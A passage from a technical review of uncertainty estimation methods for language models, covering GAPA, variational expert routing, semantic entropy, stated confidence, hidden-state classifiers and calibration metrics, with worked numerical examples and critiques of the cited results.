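GAPA guarantees unchanged predictions only for the mean logits. For classification, the paper uses the same square-root scaling as the earlier two-option formula, but divides each logit by its own factor, $\sqrt{1 + \pi v_c/8}$, before the softmax, where $v_c$ is that logit's variance. This can change which answer is most probable. If one answer has a logit of 2.0 with variance 8 and another has 1.5 with variance 0.5, the scaled logits are 0.98 and 1.37, so the second answer becomes the most probable. Users who want the original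 answers have to take them from the mean logits.

### GAPA detects unfamiliar text

Bergna and colleagues attached GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B and stored activations from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then tested whether GAPA's uncertainty could distinguish other WikiText sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. Each sequence's score was the disagreement between sampled logits, averaged over all its tokens. They reported AUROC, which here is the chance that a random web sequence scores higher than a random Wikipedia sequence.

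GAPA in a late layer, with about 1,000 or more cluster centres, beat a single temperature, even though that temperature was chosen to give the best result on the test data. Moving GAPA to the middle of the network made it noticeably worse. A Laplace approximation of the last layer did no better than chance, and its estimated curvature was close to zero.

This shows that distances between activations contain information that rescaling the logits can't recover, but not that they predict mistakes. Bergna and colleagues point out that LLaMA has probably seen text like OpenWebText in pretraining, so the web pages are unfamiliar only relative to the stored activations, and the model may predict them well. Text with familiar activations can still be ambiguous.

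For a small network trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), GAPA improved the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.846 to 0.941. But for a small network trained on digits (MNIST), it worsened the ECE on ordinary digits from 0.5% to 1.6% and the NLL from 0.068 to 0.073, because it added uncertainty to predictions that were already well calibrated.

The main limitation Bergna and colleagues give is memory use. At two bytes per number, 100,000 centres of 3,072 numbers each take about 0.6 gigabytes for every layer that uses GAPA.

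### VMoER: uncertainty about which experts to use

A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block in each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite model, for example, has 40 experts per layer and uses 8. The router multiplies the token's vector $u$ by a matrix $W_r$ to get one logit per expert, applies a softmax, and keeps the experts with the highest probabilities.

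*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) treats the choice of experts as random, partly on the grounds that small disturbances change it. Li and Wicker added noise to Granite's token vectors, with a standard deviation in each entry of 1% of the average vector length. The overlap between the old and new sets of experts (shared experts divided by all experts in either set) was only 0.42. However, the disturbance was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because over 1,536 entries the noise adds up to a vector about 39% as long as the average token vector.

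In the first version of their method, VMoER, the routing logits are random:

$$\ell \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(uW_r + \Delta\mu(u),\ L(u)L(u)^\top\bigr)$$

A small network computes the correction $\Delta\mu$ and the triangular matrix $L$ from the token, so both the mean and the spread depend on the input. The covariance can represent that two experts tend to suit the same tokens. A KL penalty pulls the distribution towards a Gaussian with variance 1 around the original logits. As in C-LoRA, each input has its own penalty, and a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean the input is ambiguous.

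At test time, the router draws 35 sets of logits, averages the resulting probabilities and then picks the experts. Suppose a layer uses two of three experts, and two draws give probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Picking separately for each draw would run all three experts. The average is (0.55, 0.20, 0.25), so the layer runs only the first and the third. This keeps the computation low, but the model never averages answers from different routes. Its confidence in the answer comes from a single run, and routing uncertainty affects that confidence only by changing which experts run and how much each contributes.

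The second version keeps the original routing logits and has a network compute a temperature $T(u)$ for each token. It divides the logits by $T(u)$ and draws the experts at random from the resulting probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the choice more random. The training loss includes the term $-\ln T(u)$, which pushes the temperature up unless more random routing makes the answers worse. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, this can change the answer, because it can change which experts process the token.

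### Results for VMoER

Li and Wicker fine-tuned three models with LoRA, then froze them and trained only the new routing networks, in the ten layers where noise changed the routing most. The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent, on 500 OpenBookQA questions.

| Model | Original router | Dropout in the router | Random logits | Learned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 74.6 / 25.2 | 73.4 / 3.7 | 74.0 / 1.5 | 73.6 / 5.2 |
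| Qwen | 80.4 / 12.7 | 79.8 / 6.4 | 80.2 / 1.4 | 81.8 / 2.2 |
| DeepSeek | 80.2 / 16.8 | 79.4 / 10.3 | 80.0 / 5.4 | 79.8 / 6.0 |

The improvement over the original router is large, but the smallest differences in ECE mean little, because a perfectly calibrated model with a constant confidence of 0.74 would have an average ECE of about 1.6% on 500 questions from sampling error alone. On Granite, dropout and random logits also had nearly the same NLL, 0.650 and 0.652. Using Granite's last ten layers instead of the ten most sensitive ones raised the ECE from 1.5% to 10.4%.

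Li and Wicker don't compare VMoER with ordinary temperature scaling, the simplest alternative. Their "Temp-Scale" baseline applies one temperature to the router, not to the output logits. They don't compare VMoER with a Bayesian adapter either.

On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, random logits lowered Granite's ECE from 18.3% to 2.2% but also lowered its accuracy from 55.0% to 49.4%. On ARC-Challenge, the paper reports an accuracy of 88.0%, an ECE of 1.2% and an NLL of 0.122 for the same method. These three figures can't all be right if they describe the same predictions, because that accuracy and ECE require an NLL of at least 0.13. Each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total penalty, and the ECE limits how confident the model can be on the right ones.

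Li and Wicker also fine-tuned Granite on OpenBookQA and tested whether routing uncertainty could distinguish its questions from those in MedMCQA. The entropy of the original router, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.679, while the total variance of the random logits reached 0.844. When the other questions came from ARC-Easy, which is much closer to OpenBookQA, the variance did no better than the original entropy (0.609 against 0.612). As with GAPA, these tests measure how well the method recognises unfamiliar material rather than whether it finds mistakes.

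The learned temperature alone was useless for this purpose, with an average AUROC of 0.509 over four datasets. The routing probabilities also depend on the gap between the logits, so a high temperature doesn't mean that they are close to even. With two experts, a logit gap of 4 and a temperature of 2 give the preferred expert a probability of 0.88, while a gap of 0.2 and a temperature of 1 give it only 0.55. The entropy after scaling reflects both the gap and the temperature, and its average AUROC was 0.743. Training this version is also less reliable, since the temperature can collapse unless the network's initial values are chosen carefully.

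## Uncertainty from answers, hidden states and learned temperatures

Adapters with random weights, GAPA and VMoER all need access to the model's internals, but many users have only an interface that returns text and sometimes a few token probabilities. These users can still estimate uncertainty by asking the same question several times, rewording it, or asking the model to state its confidence. Users who can read the activations can also train a small network to predict errors or to choose a temperature for each input. None of these methods needs a distribution over weights.

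### Semantic entropy

A model can word the same answer in many ways. "Shylock" and "Shylock in The Merchant of Venice" are different strings, but a model that divides its probability between them isn't unsure who the person is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to ignore such differences. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

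$$H = -\sum_{i} p(C_i)\ln p(C_i)$$

Here $p(C_i)$ is the share of answers in group $C_i$. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question of whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. Suppose ten sampled answers to it fall into three groups.

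| Group | Answers | Share | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shylock | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Antonio | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Portia | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy of the ten answers is 0.80. It would be zero if they all meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. If all ten were worded differently, entropy computed over strings instead of meanings would be 2.30 regardless of what they meant.

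Counting the answers in each group requires only their text. If the interface also returns token probabilities, a group's weight can instead be the sum of its answers' likelihoods. Longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods, so Lamb and colleagues use the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities. A four-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token then counts as 0.8 instead of 0.41.

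*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that, in the usual decomposition, a single model's semantic entropy equals the aleatoric part of the uncertainty about meaning. Estimating the epistemic part would require comparing different settings of the weights. A model that has firmly learned something false can therefore have a semantic entropy of zero.

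### Stated confidence

Asking the model for a probability along with its answer takes less computation. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConfidenceBench* with 15 models and 200 unpublished four-option questions. They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives a score of 0.1875.

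Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human volunteer had nearly the same Brier score, but that score also depends on accuracy, and Gemini was more accurate. It got 82.7% of the questions right. Stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of 0.143, so varying its confidence improved the score by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 with a constant 70.5% confidence, so the improvement was 0.103. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative.

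Small open models often barely vary their stated confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68, where AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave its maximum confidence on 97.7% of questions. A first attempt to train it to report the consistency of its answers failed because nearly all the training targets were high, so the best strategy was to state 95% every time.

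Newer large models seem to state their confidence more accurately. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are better calibrated than their predecessors when used as judges. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence and that combining stated confidence with sampling can help.

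### Sampled answers compared with stated confidence

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods on question answering, translation and summarisation. It measures how much the average quality of the answers rises as the most uncertain ones are discarded. The score, called the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for always discarding the worst answer first. The table gives results for two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, by output length in characters.

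| Method | 1–2 | 25–85 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Average dissimilarity of sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

The third method skips the grouping and averages the dissimilarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and others 0, the Shakespeare example gives $1 - (49+4+1)/100 = 0.46$. In practice the similarities are graded, so two answers that partly overlap can have a similarity between 0 and 1.

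For one-letter answers, the probability itself does best, as expected, because sampling only estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. For long answers, the probability also depends on the choice of wording, and comparing meanings works better.

Vashurin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini using only its text output. On MMLU's exam questions, the best form of stated confidence had a PRR of 0.44, while no method based on sampled answers exceeded 0.32. On TriviaQA, a set of free-text trivia questions, sampling had the higher PRR, at 0.60 compared with 0.55 for stated confidence.

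Stated confidence compares more favourably with agreement between samples in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on 17 tasks. It measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and also tried averaging agreement and stated confidence. The numbers are AUROC.

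| Subject | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

On average, combining agreement and stated confidence over two samples works better than using either signal alone over eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many questions tie. Stated confidence can separate them. If the two answers match on each of two questions, agreement is 1 both times, but stated confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 give combined scores of 0.98 and 0.80. Some results differ from the average. On law questions, agreement reached 0.668 with eight samples, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence.

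Where token probabilities are available, they remain hard to outperform on short answers. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, they ranked errors better than agreement between sampled answers did, and were the best signal for all six models. On difficult questions, every signal can be weak. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence. The sample was too small to show which of the two is better.

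### Rewording or clarifying the question

Repeated sampling uses the same prompt each time, so it can miss an error that depends on how someone phrased the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) therefore tests each question in several wordings that keep its meaning and add no hints. It calls an error a semantic illusion if the model answers at least one rewording correctly, and a confabulation if the model answers every version wrongly without expressing uncertainty.

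Whether an error counts as an illusion or a confabulation depends on how many rewordings one tries. A model that guesses independently among four options has a 94% chance of getting at least one of ten rewordings right, and its error would then count as an illusion even though every answer was a guess. Applying either definition also requires knowing the correct answer. On a new question, one can only check whether the answer changes with the wording, and this check would miss any confabulation that stays the same throughout.

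Adding a clarification can help show where a model's uncertainty comes from. Suppose the model's answers about Anna and Maria are split. If they agree once a sentence that says who won is added before the original sentence, the original was ambiguous. If they stay split, the model probably has trouble understanding the text.

### Classifiers on hidden states

A model's activations can contain information about errors that doesn't reach its answer. To use it, one runs the model on questions with known answers, records the activations in some layer at the last token of each answer, and trains a small classifier to predict whether the answer is right. In its simplest form, the predicted probability of an error is

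$$p(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ and $b$ are trained. At test time, this takes one run of the model and one dot product.

For Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for the entropy of the logits, and up to 0.837 for a classifier on the middle layer. The classifier reached only 0.619 on the first layer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares such classifiers with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for the classifiers. Models often repeat a popular misconception with confidence, so their sampled answers vary little and semantic entropy is low even though the answers are wrong.

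The classifier needs labelled answers, and it may learn features that only predict errors on that kind of question.

### Feature gaps

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, try to reduce this dependence on the training questions by restricting the classifier to three interpretable directions. They consider questions about a supplied text, and start by comparing the model's next-token distribution $P$ with an ideal one, $P^*$:

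$$-\sum_y P^*(y)\ln P(y) = H(P^*) + \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P)$$

The entropy $H(P^*)$ is the aleatoric part, since even the ideal model has it, and the KL divergence is the epistemic part. If the ideal probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 but the model gives 0.9 and 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.69 and the epistemic part is 0.51. So a model can be very confident and still have high epistemic uncertainty.

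Nobody knows $P^*$, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it with the same model given a perfect prompt. The two versions share the output matrix $W$ and differ only in their final activations, $h^*$ and $h$. This gives the bound

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P) \le 2\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^* - h\rVert$$

The difference $h^* - h$ can be written as a sum of gaps along feature directions. Bakman and colleagues assume that three features account for most of the difference: whether the model relies on the supplied text, whether it understands the text, and whether it is honest.

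To find the honesty direction, the method runs the same questions and answers twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be a liar. It subtracts the activations and takes the strongest direction among the differences. For the reliance direction, the two instructions are to look at the text and to use the model's own knowledge. For the comprehension direction, only one run has the correct answer appended to the text. The uncertainty score is a weighted sum of the activations along the three directions. The method uses 256 labelled examples to find the directions, choose a layer for each, and fit the three weights.

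The derivation supports the choice of features better than it supports the score. It gives only an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty, and a large difference in activations may hardly change the probabilities. Bakman and colleagues also assume that the ideal activation of each feature is a fixed multiple of the actual one. Under that assumption, the "gap" is the activation times a constant, and the method becomes a linear classifier that predicts errors from three inputs.

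But it works well on most of the tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the PRR on research papers (Qasper), Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) and stories (NarrativeQA) was as follows:

| Method | Qasper | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on all activations | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Feature gaps | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

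Feature gaps also held up better than the full classifier when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Their one clear failure was with Mistral-7B on NarrativeQA, where their PRR was 0.39, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to the model's context window, which 13.3% of the stories exceed. But the full classifier also used Mistral's activations and reached 0.54, so the chosen directions must be part of the problem.

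Performance also depends on the number of labels. With 64 labels instead of 256, the PRR for Mistral on Qasper fell from 0.60 to 0.38. Average token probability, which needs no labels, scored 0.51.

### A temperature for each token

A single temperature treats every input alike. *Contextual Temperature for Language Modeling* trained models in 2020 with a temperature that depends on the preceding text. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, add such a temperature to a finished model. Their method, ATS, feeds the last layer's activations $h$ into one extra transformer layer, which outputs a number $\tau_t(h)$ for each token position. The logits $z_t$ then become

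$$\hat{z}_t = z_t\,e^{\tau_t(h)}$$

so the temperature is $e^{-\tau_t(h)}$. The most probable token never changes, but the ranking of questions by confidence can. Take the two questions from the earlier comparison with a single temperature, which had logit gaps of 2.5 and 2.0. If the extra layer assigns them temperatures of 3 and 1, their confidences go from 0.92 and 0.88 to 0.70 and 0.88, which reverses their order.

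Xie and colleagues also changed the training loss. If the model's top token is right, the loss is the usual NLL. If it is wrong, the target is a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. The usual NLL can fall even when the model becomes more confident in a wrong token. For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0, and the second is right. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises the probability of the right token from 0.44 to 0.45, but it also raises that of the wrong top token from 0.49 to 0.53.

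On MMLU, the ECE of Llama-2-7B-Chat was 29.8% without scaling, 27.0% with a single temperature and 12.5% with ATS. Most of ATS's advantage over the single temperature came from its loss function, since ATS trained with the ordinary NLL had an ECE of 22.6%. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature to general instruction data rather than exam questions, which may explain why it helped so little.

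Lamb and colleagues tested ATS on free-text answers and found that a single fitted temperature generally worked better than ATS. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B, with the entropy computed from counts of sampled answers.

| Temperature | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.569 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.749 | 0.666 |
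| Learned for each token (ATS) | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.579 |
| One fitted value | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.780 |

Here even a single temperature can change how the questions rank by uncertainty, because it changes which answers the model samples. Lamb and colleagues suggest that ATS does worse because most tokens in an answer carry little meaning, and the extra layer lowers its loss by fitting those tokens instead of the few that carry the meaning.

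*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (November 2026) reports a similar result. It adjusts a small model so that its token probabilities match those of a larger one. Choosing the ideal temperature for every token would have more than doubled the improvement from using one temperature per task. But the networks trained to predict these temperatures from activations did no better than the single temperature, and sometimes slightly worse. The activations may not contain enough information to predict the right temperature, or the training may fail to extract it.

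### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

The main objection to sampling is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Other errors became much rarer as the Qwen and Llama models they tested got larger, up to 72 billion parameters, but self-consistent errors did not.

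They then tested how well different methods distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These AUROC values are for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

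The 0.46 for semantic entropy is almost inevitable, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. The classifier's drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is more informative, because it doesn't follow from how the errors were defined. When Tan and colleagues trained the classifier on trivia questions instead, it reached only 0.73 on the self-consistent science errors.

Such errors are much more common in some tasks than in others. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of hallucinated answers whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) covers only answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. For these answers, agreement between ten samples was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

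Some signals can remain informative when the answers agree. In the same test, the entropy of the final layer's token probabilities reached 0.686 and 0.732. *From Tokens to Semantics* likewise finds that, among questions whose answers all fell into one group, token probabilities typically showed more uncertainty for hallucinated answers on six of seven datasets. Neither signal helps if the model also gives every token in the answer a probability near 1.

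The other approach is to consult a second model, since different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and train another classifier on the second model's activations.

Part of the gain comes from the second model being better. On self-consistent science errors in answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier on that model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A classifier on Llama-3.1-70B had 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. But Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, also helped, with 0.813 alone and 0.845 in combination, so the two models' activations do contain different information. The second model needs only the text of the question and answer,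 so its classifier also works when an interface hides the first model's activations.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) needs only the text each model generates. It adds the disagreement between models to the variation among one model's answers, and reports better error detection than with self-consistency alone. It also notes that models with similar training data can make the same errors, so their agreement can make a wrong answer look more certain.

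## Scoring inputs and testing the scores

Ten sampled adapters give ten sets of probabilities for a question, but a program deciding whether to use the answer needs a single number. Several methods reduce the samples to a score, and they can rank the same questions differently. The usual test, expected calibration error, can't show whether the scores vary usefully between questions.

### Three scores from the same samples

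Let $p_m$ be the answer probabilities from sample $m$, and let $\bar p$ be their average over $M$ samples. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the answers:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. It is 0 if one answer has all the probability, 1 bit if two answers are equally likely, and 2 bits if four are. Semantic entropy is entropy computed over groups of free-text answers.

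One can take the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$, or the average of the samples' separate entropies. The difference between them is the mutual information:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out the usual reading, in which the entropy of the average is the total uncertainty, the average entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part. The table's example uses two questions with two options each, and the samples column gives the probability of option A.

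| | Samples | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Question 2 | half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

Every adapter is unsure on question 1, while on question 2 the adapters are each nearly certain but disagree. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) notes that mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the sampled predictions from their average, so it is zero only if all the samples agree. With ten samples and mild disagreement, the formula gives a value about 10% too low on average, because each sample pulls the average towards itself. This bias affects all questions about equally, so it hardly changes their ranking.

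The averaged prediction is 0.5 on both questions, so the difference matters mainly for choosing which one to label next. Labeling question 2 would show which adapters are wrong.

Mutual information can therefore be a poor predictor of errors. Suppose all the samples give the answer to one question a probability of 0.55, while on another question half give 0.99 and half give 0.80. If the averages are well calibrated, the chance of an error is 45% on the first question and about 10% on the second. But the mutual information is 0 on the first and 0.08 bits on the second, so the answer that is more likely to be correct gets the higher uncertainty score. The entropy of the average, or its largest probability, ranks the two correctly.

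A plain adapter has only one set of weights, so its mutual information is zero on every question. When Samplawski and colleagues let each method choose its own training examples, they used entropy for the plain adapter and mutual information for the Bayesian ones, so any difference in the results could come from the score as well as the weight distribution.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether mutual information and average entropy are appropriate measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several desirable properties that mutual information lacks. One is being largest under complete ignorance. Samples spread evenly between 0 and 1 reveal nothing about the right probability, yet their mutual information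 is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit when half the samples are 0 and half are 1. The same gap between samples also gives higher mutual information near 0 or 1. Samples of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.03 bits, while samples of 0.8 and 1.0 give 0.11 bits. The paper also cites evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the data are noticeably ambiguous.

### A perfect ECE with no variation between inputs

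The table below shows three models on 100 questions with two options each. All three give the same answers and get 70 right, but their confidence differs.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the first 50 (45 right) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on the other 50 (25 right) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.145 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NLL | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
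| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Models 1 and 2 both have a perfect ECE, although model 1's confidence is the same on every question and so doesn't help find the 30 mistakes. ECE measures only whether confidence matches accuracy on average within each bin. By that measure model 3 is the worst of the three, even though its confidence separates the easier questions from the harder ones exactly as well as model 2's.

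AUROC measures that separation. It compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\#(\text{right} > \text{wrong}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#(\text{ties})}{n_{\text{right}} \times n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Model 2 has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and another 850 are ties, each counted as half, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100 = 0.74. For model 1 every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered, so it does not measure calibration and is the same for models 2 and 3.

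Comparing AUROC between models that make different mistakes is also risky. Suppose more training corrects 20 of model 2's 25 errors on the harder questions but leaves its confidence unchanged. Accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.50 because the training removed errors that were easy to spot.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so for model 1 it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Samplawski and colleagues sum the squared errors over all the answer options, which doubles the score when there are two options. Brier scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

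The score splits into parts that correspond to calibration and to variation between questions. Group the $N$ questions by confidence, so that group $g$ has $n_g$ questions, confidence $c_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(c_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(a_g - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; a(1-a)$$

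The last term depends only on accuracy and is 0.21 for all three models. Resolution improves the score when confidence varies with the difficulty of the question. It is 0 for model 1, which has only one group. For models 2 and 3 it is 0.04, because the accuracy of each group differs from the overall accuracy by 0.2. The calibration term is 0 for models 1 and 2 and 0.024 for model 3.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a result that explains why this split is useful. Recalibration replaces each confidence with another according to a fixed rule. For scores like the Brier score and the NLL, the calibration part equals the improvement from the best possible recalibration. Replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.7 with 0.5 turns model 3 into model 2. No such rule can turn model 1 into model 2, because it would have to map 0.7 to two different values. So anyone with enough held-out labels can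 fix poor calibration afterwards, but resolution has to come from the method itself.

A single temperature is a restricted form of recalibration. A temperature of about 2.1 would lower model 3's confidence from 0.99 to 0.9, but no finite temperature would lower a confidence of 0.7 to 0.5.

NLL splits in the same way, with a KL divergence as the calibration term, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. That is why model 3 has a better Brier score than model 1 but a slightly worse NLL.

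### Abstention curves

An abstention curve plots a model's error rate on the questions it is most confident about against the share of questions it answers. Model 2 has an error rate of 10% when it answers half of the questions, 23% when it answers three quarters and 30% when it answers them all. Model 1's curve is flat at 30% because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The prediction rejection ratio, used earlier to compare methods for free-text answers, summarises a similar curve in one number.

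Unlike AUROC, the curve takes accuracy into account. In the example where more training made AUROC worse, the curve would clearly show the improvement, staying flat at 10% errors instead of rising to 30%.

Like AUROC, the abstention curve depends only on how confidence ranks the questions. Choosing where to stop answering also requires calibrated confidence or labelled data. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a human check has a loss of 0.4. A model should then answer only if its confidence is above 0.6. Model 2 answers 50 questions, gets 5 wrong and leaves the other 50 to a human, for a total loss of 5 + 20 = 25. Model 3 has the same abstention curve, but its confidence is always above 0.6, so it answers every question and has a loss of 30, no better than model 1.

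### Tests on shifted inputs

Tests with distribution shift measure whether confidence falls when the questions differ from those in training. Wang and colleagues introduced a version, later reused by Rahmati and colleagues, in which a model is fine-tuned on elementary science questions from OpenBookQA and then tested on questions from ARC (a smaller shift) and on college chemistry and physics questions (a larger shift). Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor test because fine-tuning improves the model little on most of these datasets and the results mainly reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

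They prefer shifts they can control. One of their tests uses SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and adds random noise to the pixels of the test images. The strongest noise has a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The entropy of the wrong predictions stayed low for plain adapters and was much higher for BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA, but temperature scaling was competitive with these Bayesian methods.

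A model with the same high entropy on every image would do well on a measure that only looks at the entropy of wrong answers. One therefore also needs the entropy of the right answers, or an AUROC computed on the noisy images.

Another of their tests presents the same logic problem as either a circuit diagram or a formula. Models trained on diagrams also did well on formulas, but models trained on formulas did poorly on diagrams. The test can therefore show whether uncertainty rises when an unfamiliar notation causes errors and stays low when it doesn't.

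Pooling familiar and shifted questions can make a score look better than it is. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 familiar questions and gets 90 right, and a confidence of 0.4 on each of 100 shifted questions and gets 40 right. The confidence is constant within each set, so the AUROC there is 0.50. Over all 200 questions it is 0.77, because the confidence shows which set a question came from. That can be useful, but it doesn't help to find the errors within either set, so each set needs its own AUROC.

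### ECE on small test sets

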